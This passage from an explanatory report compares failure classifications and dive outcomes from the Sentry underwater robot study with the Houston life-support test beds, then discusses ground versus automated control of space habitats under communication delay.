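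This method is more systematic than the Houston lists, but it could miss a mistake that both models made, because the authors reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. The models also relied only on the operators' accounts, which may leave out a problem or misstate its cause.

Each failure has three parts in their scheme:

- **Cause:** hardware, software, the environment or a person.
- **Condition:** whether the failure is constant or intermittent, which state of the robot or its surroundings it is connected with, whether it comes before, during or after that state, and whether the state really caused it.
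- **Effect:** the mission ends early, the robot departs from its expected behaviour, or its condition gets worse without an obvious change in behaviour.

A "failure" includes any departure from the plan, even if the dive succeeds. On one dive, a methane sensor attached to the outside of Sentry created uneven drag, and the vehicle wandered off its survey lines when it went too fast. It still finished the planned survey, and the operators limited its speed on later surveys. The equivalent in Houston would have been an unforeseen event followed by a changed set point.

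| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 253 | 56.9% |
| A departure from the plan, but the mission succeeded | 168 | 37.8% |
| Mission failed | 24 | 5.4% |

Seven in eight of the dives with a failure (168 of 192) still achieved their goals. This fits the Houston engineers' view that a fault does not always require abandoning the whole operation. However, the totals combine recoveries by the robot and by its operators, so they do not show how often people had to intervene.

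The paper reports that hardware failures were the most common kind, but that no single cause accounted for a majority. It does not give the share for each cause. In the few counts from the water test bed, hardware failures were also the most common, ahead of power cuts and corrupted packets. The two machines are very different, and their results agree only loosely.

The Sentry records can test some of the reasons for intervention in Houston better than others.

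| Reason in Houston | Closest cause in the Sentry study | How far the records can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Hardware | They show breakdowns and wear, but not the planned upkeep between dives |
| Unforeseen events | Environment, though any cause can be unforeseen | They include currents and weather, but not living parts of the machine |
| Changed goals or methods | Human | They combine mistakes with outside changes to the schedule |
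| Software and computer faults | Software | They show that such faults occur, but a broken computer would count as hardware |

Changed goals are the hardest to test. The instructions to the models defined a human cause as a mistake, yet the paper's examples include running out of time because of outside planning. When the Houston team switched to smaller resin beds, it was changing the experiment rather than correcting a mistake, so a study of failures could easily leave out a decision like that.

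The bacterial film that clogged the water test bed's tubes does not fit well either. It was part of the plant but was neither hardware nor software, and calling it the environment would be misleading. Sentry's dives also usually last 12 to 24 hours, so they are less likely than a months-long test to reveal a slow memory leak.

### Who controls life support now?

*HabSim-HMS* (Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that ground staff still do most of the monitoring and fault management for the station's systems. This agrees with Jones's account from 2019 and the 3T engineers' descriptions from 2007 and 2012. Conventional controllers keep each life-support machine running, people on the ground make most of the wider decisions and send most of the commands, and the crew do the manual work.

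Nobody lives on the Moon or Mars yet, so control systems for habitats there exist only as designs and simulations. Jones describes a 2018 industry study that proposed four levels of control for a deep-space system, along with software that uses probabilities to locate faults. Krishnan and colleagues, a team led by Purdue University, built a simulated lunar habitat in which software diagnoses faults and schedules repairs, and a crew can give commands through a display. A simulated control center on Earth receives the same data after a delay.

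Krishnan and colleagues also warn that adding automation to an existing complex system can make accidents more likely. They recommend designing and testing the fault-management software from early in the project. The Houston control engineers had made a similar point in 1999, when they objected to a cheap pump that could not report its speed.

Distance will limit how much people on Earth can do. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, according to Frank and colleagues. At the longest delay, a command sent in immediate response to a failure on Mars would reach the equipment 44 minutes after the failure, whereas the watchdog timers in the water test bed acted after five minutes.
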